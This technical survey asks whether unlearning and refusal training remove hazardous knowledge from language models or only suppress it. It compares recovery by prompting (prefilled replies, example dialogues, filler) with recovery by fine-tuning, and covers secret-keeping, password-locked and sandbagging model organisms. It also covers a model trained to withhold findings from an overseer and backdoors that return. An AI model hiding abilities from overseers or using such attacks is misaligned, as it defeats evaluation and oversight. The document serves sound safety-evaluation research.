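When the methods disagree, the most common pattern is that prompting fails to recover the knowledge but fine-tuning succeeds, as with Representation Rerouting. If a control model that was never trained on the knowledge doesn't improve after the same fine-tuning, the knowledge was in the weights and the prompts missed it. How much this matters depends on who has the weights. A company that keeps them private might reasonably value a block that has held against every prompt tried so far, but if it releases them, anyone can remove the block in a few training steps.

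On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, RMU lowered Zephyr's score from 42.6% to 27.7%. Łucki and colleagues' prefix brought it back to 35.3%, and their activation edit brought it back to 41.6%. The edit shows that nearly all of the lost knowledge was still in the model. The prefix recovered only about half of the lost score, so a test using the prefix alone would have overestimated how much knowledge RMU destroyed.

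A prompt sometimes recovers knowledge that a more invasive test misses. The logit lens recovered almost nothing from the RMU biology model, yet a prefix raised the same model's score to 53.9%. In the NPO cybersecurity model, a prefix raised the score from 32.7% to 37.0%, while the activation edit lowered it to 23.4%. The edit broke the model, lowering its MMLU score to 25.6%, about what guessing would give. Once a tester has ruled out that the prompt itself supplied the information, its success is stronger evidence that the knowledge remains than these failures are that it is gone.

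The most revealing disagreement between the methods would come from a model that resists relearning on separate facts but gives the answers when its prompt is changed. Xiao and colleagues' final model would be a good one to test. If adding a page of harmless filler to the prompt raised its score from 22.8% to 50%, but did not raise the score of a never-trained control, the hazardous facts would still be in the weights. Its resistance to relearning would then show only that the block is hard to train away.

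## Trials on models whose knowledge is known in advance

When prompting and fine-tuning disagree about what knowledge remains in an unlearned model's weights, researchers have no direct way to check which is right. They can instead try the recovery methods on models whose knowledge they control. These trials measure a method's miss rate, which is how often it recovers nothing from a model in which the knowledge is present but suppressed, and its false-alarm rate, which is how often it reports a recovery from a model that never had the knowledge.

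### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they have it. The Taboo models give hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") in a guessing game but never say it. The word doesn't appear in their training conversations, so they have to infer it from the hints. The User Gender models answer questions as if they knew the user was a woman (or, in another version, a man), but say they can't tell when the user asks. Both families are versions of Gemma 2 9B, trained on a few hundred examples mixed with ten times as much ordinary chat. The third family, based on Llama 3.3 70B, follows an extra instruction encoded in Base64 in the prompt, such as replying in the style of a telegram, but won't reveal it.

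Before trying to extract the secrets, Cywiński and colleagues gave the models tasks that require knowing them. The trained models did far better than the original Gemma and Llama, and about as well as the originals did with the secret written in their prompt. So a method that fails on these models has missed knowledge they have. The hidden instruction tests whether prompting can overcome trained concealment, but not whether it can recover stored knowledge, because the model receives the instruction in its prompt.

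A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret. It was given the kind of secret to look for, the tested model's reply to a direct question, and the output of one recovery method. For the hidden instruction, the figures below are similarity scores for the best of five guesses.

| Added to the direct question and reply | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
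| Nothing | 1.1% | 13.4% | 50.5% |
| Many example dialogues that give up secrets | 1.5% | 18.0% | 56.1% |
| Noise in the activations | 1.4% | 16.8% | 57.1% |
| Logit lens | 4.1% | 21.4% | 66.2% |
| Words most similar to the activations | 2.8% | 52.2% | 57.9% |
| Descriptions of active features | 1.4% | 26.3% | 87.0% |
| Prefilled reply | 4.3% | 95.9% | 95.5% |
| Prefilled user turn | 7.2% | 96.8% | 97.7% |

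The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into parts that people or other models can label. To prefill a user turn, the tester writes the start of the user's next message and lets the model finish it.

Guessing the gender is right 50% of the time, so those accuracy figures need a correction. If an attack exposes the gender in a share d of attempts and the auditor guesses in the rest, the auditor's accuracy is d + (1 − d)/2. By this formula, the prefilled user turn exposes the gender in about 95% of attempts and the example dialogues in about 12%. The two attacks therefore miss the same knowledge in the same weights about 5% and 88% of the time.

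Prefilling probably did best because the models learned to conceal their knowledge from examples of an assistant declining to answer, and a prefilled reply starts after the point where the assistant would decline. Prefilling the user's turn avoids the assistant's role. The internal methods had a different problem, which is that a model can decline a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not be present in the activations. When the Taboo models were giving hints, which required them to rely on the secret word, the logit lens raised the auditor's success from 42.1% to 84.0%.

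Cywiński and colleagues checked for false alarms by taking the same readings from the original models. The auditor's success fell to 19.4% with logit-lens readings from the original Gemma, which had no secret word, so the readings from the trained model were real evidence of the secret. However, the original Llama gave a weak signal about the hidden instruction because it could already decode some Base64.

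Even the best attack in the table failed to recover the secret word about 93% of the time. After a prefill, the model rarely refused, but it usually named a wrong word, such as "secret". Cywiński and colleagues suspect that training had suppressed the English word itself. Asking for the word in another language didn't help on its own, but combining that request with a prefill worked far better. A tester who didn't know the model had a secret word might well have stopped at the first wrong answer.

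### Abilities that need a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities instead of facts by fine-tuning models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password shows how much there is to recover. They count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, excluding prompts that in effect supply the ability. For example, a prompt may ask the model to translate like a professional but may not include a French–English dictionary.

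Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the abilities by fine-tuning, without using the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject also tended to unlock others, even when each subject had its own password. Recovery was often far from complete when the only demonstrations came from a weaker model. These models don't provide a useful estimate of how often prompting misses hidden knowledge, because the researchers made no special effort to make them resist prompting and call them a poor fit for testing it.

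Hofstätter and colleagues made a harder version in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by combining the password with circuit breaking, which trains a model's internal activations, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting models withstood prompts on code generation but not fine-tuning.

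Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, used both kinds of model, in versions based on Mistral's base and instruction-tuned models. Their accuracy figures show no fixed order between prompts and fine-tuning:

| Method | Password, base | Password, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
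|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled reply | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five solved examples | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

On the models protected only by a password, both prompts beat both kinds of fine-tuning, whose results varied widely between runs. Circuit breaking blocked the solved examples in both versions, but it blocked prefilling only in the instruction-tuned one. If these were four-choice questions, as in the benchmarks the paper describes, scores of 25–28% are close to chance. Without the same models' scores when given the password, it's hard to say what share of the ability any method recovered.

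Niyigaba and colleagues also told unmodified models, whose knowledge was certainly intact, to answer badly. Qwen3-32B scored 30.3% on WMDP under that instruction and 60.8% when a prefilled phrase committed it to giving the correct answer. The same method raised Llama-3.3-70B's score only from 14.5% to 17.0%. Fine-tuning Llama on four correct answers from MMLU raised its WMDP score to 57.9%. It can't have learned the subject from four answers to other questions, so the prefilled phrase had recovered almost none of its existing knowledge.

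### A model built to withhold

Finke and colleagues tried to make a model whose suppressed knowledge could not be recovered by prompting. The model's task is to report the security flaw in a piece of code, but it should report only flaws that a weaker model acting as its overseer would also find. The overseer sees the model's answers but not its reasoning. The table shows how often each model reported the hard flaws in the test set of 51.

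| Model | Plain request | One solved example | Ten-turn conversation | Unrelated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Qwen3.6-35B) | 71.2% | 81.0% | 76.5% | 32.0% |
| Password-locked | 0.7% | 13.7% | 39.2% | 31.4% |
| Strongest withholding model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Overseer (Qwen3-8B) | 7.8% | 28.1% | 19.6% | 9.2% |

In its hidden reasoning, the strongest model still named the hard flaws about as often as the original did, yet none of the three prompts recovered any of the knowledge it had just written there. Fine-tuning the model on unrelated chat for much longer did eventually work. It reported at most 14% of the hard flaws after up to 384 steps, but 40% after 512, roughly what the original reported after a shorter fine-tune. Finke and colleagues trained the model with the multi-turn attack in mind, so this is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

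The overseer's scores give a rough idea of false alarms. It usually can't find these flaws, yet one solved example in the prompt raised its score to 28.1%. The password-locked model's 13.7% with the same kind of prompt is therefore poor evidence of a hidden ability. Its 39.2% in conversation is better evidence, since the overseer reached only 19.6%. However, the overseer is a smaller and different model, so it isn't a proper control.

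### Politically censored facts

Researchers gave all the models above something artificial to hide. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead studied Chinese models that refuse questions or give false answers on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. These models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they must know at least part of what they withhold. Casademunt and colleagues wrote 90 questions and collected over 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model. They counted a fact as recovered if, over ten replies, the censored model stated it more often than contradicted it.

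| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 68.8% | 26.5% | 26.1% |
| Prefilled reply | 77.4% | 36.7% | – |
| Prefilled user turn | 53.6% | 18.4% | – |
| Text to continue, without chat markers | 85.1% | 60.9% | 86.7% |
| Sixteen truthful answers on other topics | 85.9% | 49.7% | 92.0% |
| Fine-tuning on honesty in general | 77.3% | 73.2% | – |

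Neither the examples nor the fine-tuning data touched on the censored subjects, so they can't have supplied the facts. The text without chat markers is a little more suspect because it presented a "Chinese AI" giving an official answer and then an "Unbiased AI" about to correct it. From this framing, a model with no knowledge of Xinjiang might infer that a policy had restricted something, but a model could hardly infer that the dissident Liu Xiaobo was detained over a manifesto called Charter 08.

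These models are more realistic than secret-keeping ones, but nobody recorded which facts each model had learned before its developer censored it. Fine-tuning recovered 73.2% of the facts from the 8B model. The model may still be suppressing some of the rest, or it may never have learned them.

### Models known to lack the knowledge

Measuring false alarms is harder for real subjects, because someone has to train a model without any material on them. O'Brien and colleagues trained such models by filtering the training data, and their results show which methods add knowledge instead of recovering it. Their open-book results imply that a test that allows relevant passages in the prompt will appear to recover knowledge from a model that has none. Short fine-tuning is much less likely to cause a false alarm. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training on the missing material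 as earlier safeguards added after pretraining, whereas a few general biology examples were enough to reverse most of RMU's effect. A filter can miss some documents, however, so the filtered models may still contain traces of the knowledge.

A model that was never trained on TOFU's invented authors certainly knows nothing about them, but the false-alarm rate still depends heavily on how answers are scored, as Reisizadeh and colleagues showed when they scored such a model on the best of many samples. Fine-tuning can also cause false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), training on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of models that hid abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that were not hiding any.

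Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, is another way to make a model without the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first trained a model that had unwanted knowledge to imitate one that had never had it. A little fine-tuning still brought the knowledge back, so behaving like a model that never had the knowledge doesn't prove that it has been removed. They then trained a freshly initialised network on the outputs of an unlearned model, and it learned the visible behaviour but little of the hidden ability. These two models would be very useful for calibrating a recovery test, because they answer ordinary questions similarly but differ in what their weights hold. A good test should recover the knowledge from the unlearned model but not from the new network.

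### How far one result should move a belief

With both error rates, a reader can work out how much a result should count. Let s be the chance that a test recovers knowledge that is present (one minus the miss rate), and let f be the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a success = odds before × s / f

odds after a failure = odds before × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

Suppose the reader starts at even odds (50%) that the knowledge is present. A good attack recovers the knowledge 70% of the time when it is present and gives a false positive 5% of the time when it is absent. One success multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.05 = 14, which raises the reader's belief to 93%. One failure multiplies the starting odds by 0.3/0.95 ≈ 0.32, which lowers it to 24%. The table compares this attack with two worse tests. All the rates are assumed.

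| Test | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good attack, strict scoring | 30% | 5% | 93% | 24% |
| Weak attack, strict scoring | 90% | 5% | 67% | 49% |
| Good attack, loose scoring | 10% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

When the weak attack fails, it lowers the belief by only about one point. The plain prefill on the Taboo models was this kind of attack. The last row is close to best-of-128 scoring on TOFU, where the original model succeeded on 88.6% of the questions and the control on 62.2%, so a success is weak evidence that a model has the knowledge. A failure seems to be stronger evidence, though weaker than the table suggests, because a model that suppresses its knowledge would succeed less often than the original.

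The tester's starting belief that the model knows the answer also matters. For a model that has only had refusal training, 90% might be reasonable, since that training does not reward the model for losing facts. A success with the good attack would then raise the belief to 99%, and a failure would lower it to 74%. For a model pretrained on filtered data, the tester might start at 5%. A success would raise this only to 42%, and the tester should look for a leak in the prompt or the filter before deciding that the model knew the answer.

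In practice, the miss rate is the least certain number. Cywiński and colleagues used a thousand prompt–reply pairs for each of these two families, so their averages are precise, but they cover only three Taboo models and two gender models. Prefilling the user turn exposed gender about 95% of the time and the secret word 7% of the time. A tester with a new model doesn't know which family it resembles. If both are equally likely, s, the chance of success when the model has the knowledge, is about 51%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a tester who starts out 50% confident that the model has the knowledge would be 91% confident after a success and still 34% confident after a failure. Uncertainty about the miss rate makes failures much harder to interpret than successes.

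### Whether trial models resemble safety-trained ones

Error rates measured on a trial model apply to an ordinary model only if both models hide knowledge in similar ways. Secret-keeping models seem a fair stand-in for models with refusal training, because in both cases fine-tuning teaches the model to decline without pressure to remove the knowledge. They are a worse stand-in for unlearned models. A Taboo model has to keep using its secret word to give hints, so its training keeps the word accessible. Unlearning with RMU has no such requirement, so miss rates from secret-keeping models probably underestimate those for unlearned models.

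Locks that researchers add late may also be unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small transformers trained with a password from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock as those given one through later fine-tuning. They also warn that a password-locked model can follow one simple rule, while real models may hide abilities in ways that depend on context in a more complicated manner. Small training sets can also introduce artefacts. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo models without mixing in ordinary chat, and the internal methods looked unrealistically effective on them.

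A prompt's record on the purpose-built secret-keeping models was a poor guide to its performance on the censored models. Prefilling the user's turn was the best method on all three secret-keeping families, but it recovered fewer facts than a plain question from both censored Qwen models. Qwen3-32B tended to finish the user's message and then write another censored answer. Example dialogues were nearly useless on the secret-keeping models but among the best methods on the censored ones, although the examples were different.

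A closer trial for unlearning could use Deeb and Roger's model with the birthdays in its frozen layers. The facts must still be there, although a real unlearning method has hidden them. Testing prompts on that model would measure how often prompting fails to recover knowledge that has survived unlearning.

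## What a failed recovery leaves open

If every prompt fails, the model may lack the knowledge, or the tester may not have found the right prompt. More attempts make the second explanation less likely, but only for the kinds of prompt the tester has tried.

### How much thousands of failures rule out

Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from one source, such as a language model that writes rewordings, and all of them fail. If a share p of that source's prompts would succeed, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

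p ≈ 3/n

so the tester can be 95% confident that the source's success rate is below 3/n. Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to such evidence, warns that seeing no cases doesn't show that a treatment never causes the effect.

REBEL tries at most 4,220 prompts on one question, which gives a limit of 0.071%, or about one prompt in 1,400. The rule doesn't strictly apply to REBEL, because Rybak and colleagues evolve later prompts from earlier ones. The limit concerns how often prompts from the source work, but an attacker needs only one that does. If one prompt in a million works, 4,220 random attempts will all fail 99.6% of the time. Yet a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ strings of ten tokens, so at that rate about 10³⁹ of them would work.

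The limit also doesn't cover prompts that the source never produces. In Jang and colleagues' tests, Hindi filler recovered far more of the ELM models' knowledge than English filler did. A tester whose source wrote only in English would not have discovered this, however many prompts they drew.

### Identical answers from different networks

Even if every possible prompt failed to recover the knowledge, that wouldn't show it was gone. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, prove that two networks can give the same output for every input while one still contains all the knowledge in the original network.

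Let f be the original network, and let h_f(x) be the features it computes from an input x in its last hidden layer. Let g be any other network, such as a never-trained control, with features h_g(x), output weights V_g and a constant b_g. Now build a third network, g̃, that computes both sets of features but multiplies f's features by zero:

g̃(x) = [V_g, 0] · [h_g(x); h_f(x)] + b_g = V_g h_g(x) + b_g = g(x)

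The output probabilities of g̃ and g are identical for every input, so any score that depends only on outputs is the same for both. But a linear probe can read from g̃ anything it could read from f.

In a toy example of the zeros' effect, a network answers two-choice questions. The feature t(x) is +1 when the first option is right and −1 when the second is. The network gives the first option a probability of σ(w · t(x)), where w is a weight and σ is the logistic function.

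| Network | Feature t(x) | Weight w | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Present | 4 | 98% |
| Never-trained control | Absent | – | 50% |
| Padded network | Present | 0 | 50% |

Rewording a question doesn't help the padded network, because w starts at zero and zero times any feature is zero. Training on a single question with its right answer does help, because each step raises w by the learning rate times the probability still on the wrong answer. With a learning rate of 1, the network gives the right answer a probability of 83% after five steps and 91% after ten. It improves equally on all the questions it was not trained on, whereas the control would learn nothing about them.

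The proof shows that such networks can exist, but it doesn't show that unlearning produces them. It also requires a network with room for the extra features. Some simple unlearning methods do come close to producing such networks. For example, deleting an image classifier's output for one class reduces its accuracy on that class to zero and leaves every hidden layer unchanged.

Lee and colleagues found similar evidence in their work on distillation in language models. They trained a model to imitate one that lacked the unwanted knowledge (in one case, of Korean), but it still relearned that knowledge much faster than the model it copied. They had matched the two models only on samples of text, so the two might still have responded differently to some prompt.

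### A backdoor that came back

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also studied backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker trains into a model. They added a trigger (a small patch, a faint noise pattern or a slight warp) to 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and relabelled those images. The network learned to put any image with the trigger into the attacker's chosen class.

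The defender knew only a tenth of the poisoned images. After retraining from scratch without those images, the attack still worked 76–100% of the time, because the network still learned the trigger from the other poisoned images. Editing one layer cut the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8% and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 0.2 points. The edit removed the directions in which activations on the known poisoned images differed most from those on clean images.

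They then trained the edited networks on batches of 120 clean images and eight poisoned ones. Training on these batches could teach a network the trigger from scratch, so they gave the same training to networks that had never seen it. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on validation images.

| Trigger | Network | Before | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Edited | 1% | 3% | 98% | 99% |
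| Patch | Never poisoned | 1% | 1% | 4% | 20% |
| Noise | Edited | 9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise | Never poisoned | 0% | 1% | 88% | 98% |
| Warp | Edited | 6% | 10% | 66% | 91% |
| Warp | Never poisoned | 1% | 2% | 8% | 49% |

The patch returned within five steps, far too fast for the networks to have learned it anew. For the noise pattern, only the first step is good evidence, because a clean network had nearly learned that trigger by the fifth. A new trigger of the same kind reached only 6–11% after five steps, so the edited networks were not just quick to learn triggers. Someone who tested the edited networks only by showing them the trigger would have seen it fail more than nine times in ten, and might well have concluded that it was gone.

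### What a probe should find

Since outputs can't settle the question, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare a network's hidden layers with those of networks retrained without the forgotten data. Their test on forgetting cats shows why successful unlearning doesn't require a probe to find nothing. They took CIFAR-10 networks, kept the hidden layers fixed, and fitted a new output layer on labelled images that included cats.

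| Network | Accuracy on cats | Accuracy on cats with a new output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8% | 85.1% |
| Retrained without cats | 0% | 65.8% |
| Fine-tuned on the other classes | 7.2% | 83.3% |
| SalUn | 0% | 87.6% |
| Projection edit | 3.3% | 0% |

The retrained networks had never seen a cat, but they had learned features for recognising dogs and other animals, which the new output layer could use to pick out cats. SalUn trains the weights most sensitive to the forgotten images, using random labels for those images. Its outputs match retraining perfectly here, but cats are as easy to recognise from its hidden layers as before. The projection edit, the same kind used in the backdoor study, removed too much, including features that a network would have learned without ever seeing a cat.

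Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore train several networks from scratch without the forgotten data, and calculate at each layer

ProbeGap = |probe score of the unlearned network − average probe score of the retrained networks|

For cats, the gap is about 22 points for SalUn and 66 points for the projection edit, although a tester who used zero as the target would have judged the edit perfect.

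Other probe results need the same comparison. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports image networks that almost never name the forgotten class, although linear probes identify it roughly 55–85% of the time. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers and, for most of them, could restore much of the forgotten information by steering internal features. These results are evidence of suppression to the extent that they exceed what could be recovered from a retrained network, which was 66% in the cat test.

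Retrained networks also differ from one another. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten of them and compared other networks' activations with theirs on images of a forgotten class, scoring similarity from 0 to 1. On average, a separate retrained network scored 0.80 and the original network scored 0.58. A network treated with SCRUB, an unlearning method that had brought accuracy on the class to zero, scored 0.52. SCRUB had made the outputs look like those of a retrained network but moved the activations further away.

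Yong and colleagues treat a result outside the range of the retrained networks as evidence of a mismatch, but they don't treat a result within that range as proof of forgetting. A probe may miss information that another kind of probe would find, or that is easier to read at a different layer. In one of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, a linear probe at the edited layer explained only 1.4% of the variation in whether an image showed the forgotten digit, but one layer later it explained 46%.

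Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test language models, which are usually too expensive to retrain even once. Retraining is feasible on the TOFU benchmark, where Lee, Kim and Jo already make a similar comparison, layer by layer, with their activation-patching score.

### Knowledge that no prompt can reach

Finding knowledge inside a model doesn't prove that some prompt would bring it out. In the padded network, a probe can read all of the original network's features and a few training steps can restore the answers, but no prompt can restore them.

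Recovering answers through fine-tuning also doesn't establish whether a prompt attack that nobody has invented yet could recover them. In Che and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning restored most of the answers that the Representation Rerouting model had lost, while prompts restored almost none. These results are consistent both with a better prompt existing and with the block holding against every prompt.

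### When a long enough prompt must work

Exact zeros are a special case, and ordinary training is more likely to make an unwanted behaviour very rare than impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions a prompt can always bring such a behaviour back. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture

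P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. After the model reads a prompt s, the odds that it continues as the bad component would are

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

A prompt that is much more likely under P₋ than under P₊ therefore makes bad behaviour more likely. If each sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of the odds by at least β on average, the guaranteed prompt length, in sentences, is

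(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

where ε is how close the model's average behaviour score must come to the bad component's, on a scale from −1 to 1. Take α = 10⁻⁹, β = 5 and ε = 0.1. The formula gives 4.9, so five sentences are enough. Making the behaviour a billion times rarer still raises this only to about nine. With α at one in a billion, a tester who sampled 4,220 unprompted sentences would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

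Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B chat with disagreeable statements. They couldn't extract a real bad component, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to be disagreeable and prompted the chat model with sentences from the copy. The chat model began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, close to their theoretical estimate. A system prompt encouraging good behaviour delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was five times larger in the chat model than in its base model. If so, RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out, though they leave this as a conjecture.

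The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the bad component has some weight, stays distinguishable from the good one however long the text gets, and keeps behaving badly after any prompt. Its guarantee covers only the next sentence. An attacker also can't sample from the bad component directly, so they need a substitute like the fine-tuned copy.

Applying the theorem to knowledge is even harder. A language model gives almost every answer some probability, so even a never-trained control will sometimes produce the right one, but the theorem needs a component that answers correctly whatever the prompt. Also, a few rude sentences can bring out rudeness without supplying anything else, but sentences from a knowledgeable component may state the missing facts, in which case the prompt has injected the answers.

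A prompt of related material, such as the ordinary biology questions that recovered suppressed knowledge from Diamant and colleagues' ELM version of Zephyr, avoids this problem. The questions' effect is roughly what Wolf and colleagues' picture would predict if ELM had reduced an expert component's weight but left it in place.

This theorem doesn't contradict the one about padded networks. In a padded network, the hidden features have no effect on the output, so there is no weight for a prompt to increase. But a tester can't distinguish a weight of zero from a very small one using a finite number of failed prompts.

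### Out of reach or out of the weights

What counts as removal depends partly on its purpose. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper et al., 2024) distinguishes removing data's influence on a model's parameters from suppressing information in its outputs, and warns that treating the two as interchangeable confuses policy.

Under an operational definition, knowledge is gone when no feasible input can bring it out. This definition makes sense for a model that a company serves through an interface, because users can affect the model only through its inputs and gain nothing from knowledge they can't extract. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, calls suppression the more pragmatic choice, because full erasure is hard to guarantee and may damage the rest of the model. The operational definition is stricter than erasure in one respect, since an answer that the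 model works out from clues in the prompt also counts as a failure.

But "feasible" needs a specific definition. A developer could state how many queries an attacker may make, what the attacker already knows, and whether the attacker can search for prompts on a similar model. The claim would then cover attackers within those limits, and the developer would need to revise it when better attacks appear.

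A storage definition requires the knowledge to be absent from the weights. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", defends a version of this view. The paper uses a model trained without the forgotten data as the standard, and argues that lowering the probability of certain outputs is not deletion. The storage definition matters most once a developer publishes the weights, because even a block that holds against every prompt then offers little protection. A fine-tuning service creates much the same problem even if the weights stay private, because customers can change the weights with their own examples.

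A developer's own updates may also undo a block. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) describes three small language models in which researchers erased a fact about the Eiffel Tower and then two unrelated concepts. In Qwen2-0.5B, the loss on the fact was 0.05 before any edit, 8.91 after the fact was erased, and 4.85 after the other two erasures. For a single token, the drop from 8.91 to 4.85 would make the right answer about 58 times more likely, though still under 1%. The fact also partly returned in a second model, while the third had barely learned it to begin with. This would not be a worry under the storage definition if the fact were truly absent, but a developer who relies on a block should test it again after every update.

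Proving absence is possible for some models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built image classifiers from fixed, hand-designed features and an output layer whose weights they calculated with an exact formula from sums over the training data. To delete an image, they subtracted its contribution from the sums, recalculated the weights, and rechecked any other choices that the deletion might change. The result matched full retraining, up to rounding error, for all 2,400 deletion requests they tried. However, the classifier with hand-designed features was right on only 49% of CIFAR-10 images. Features from a pretrained network raised this to 98%, but the guarantee then didn't cover the data used to pretrain that network.

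Nobody has a comparable formula for a large language model. The nearest, imperfect equivalent is to keep the material out of pretraining, as O'Brien and colleagues did. A developer who plans to serve a model now and publish its weights later should therefore decide before pretraining which knowledge to leave out.
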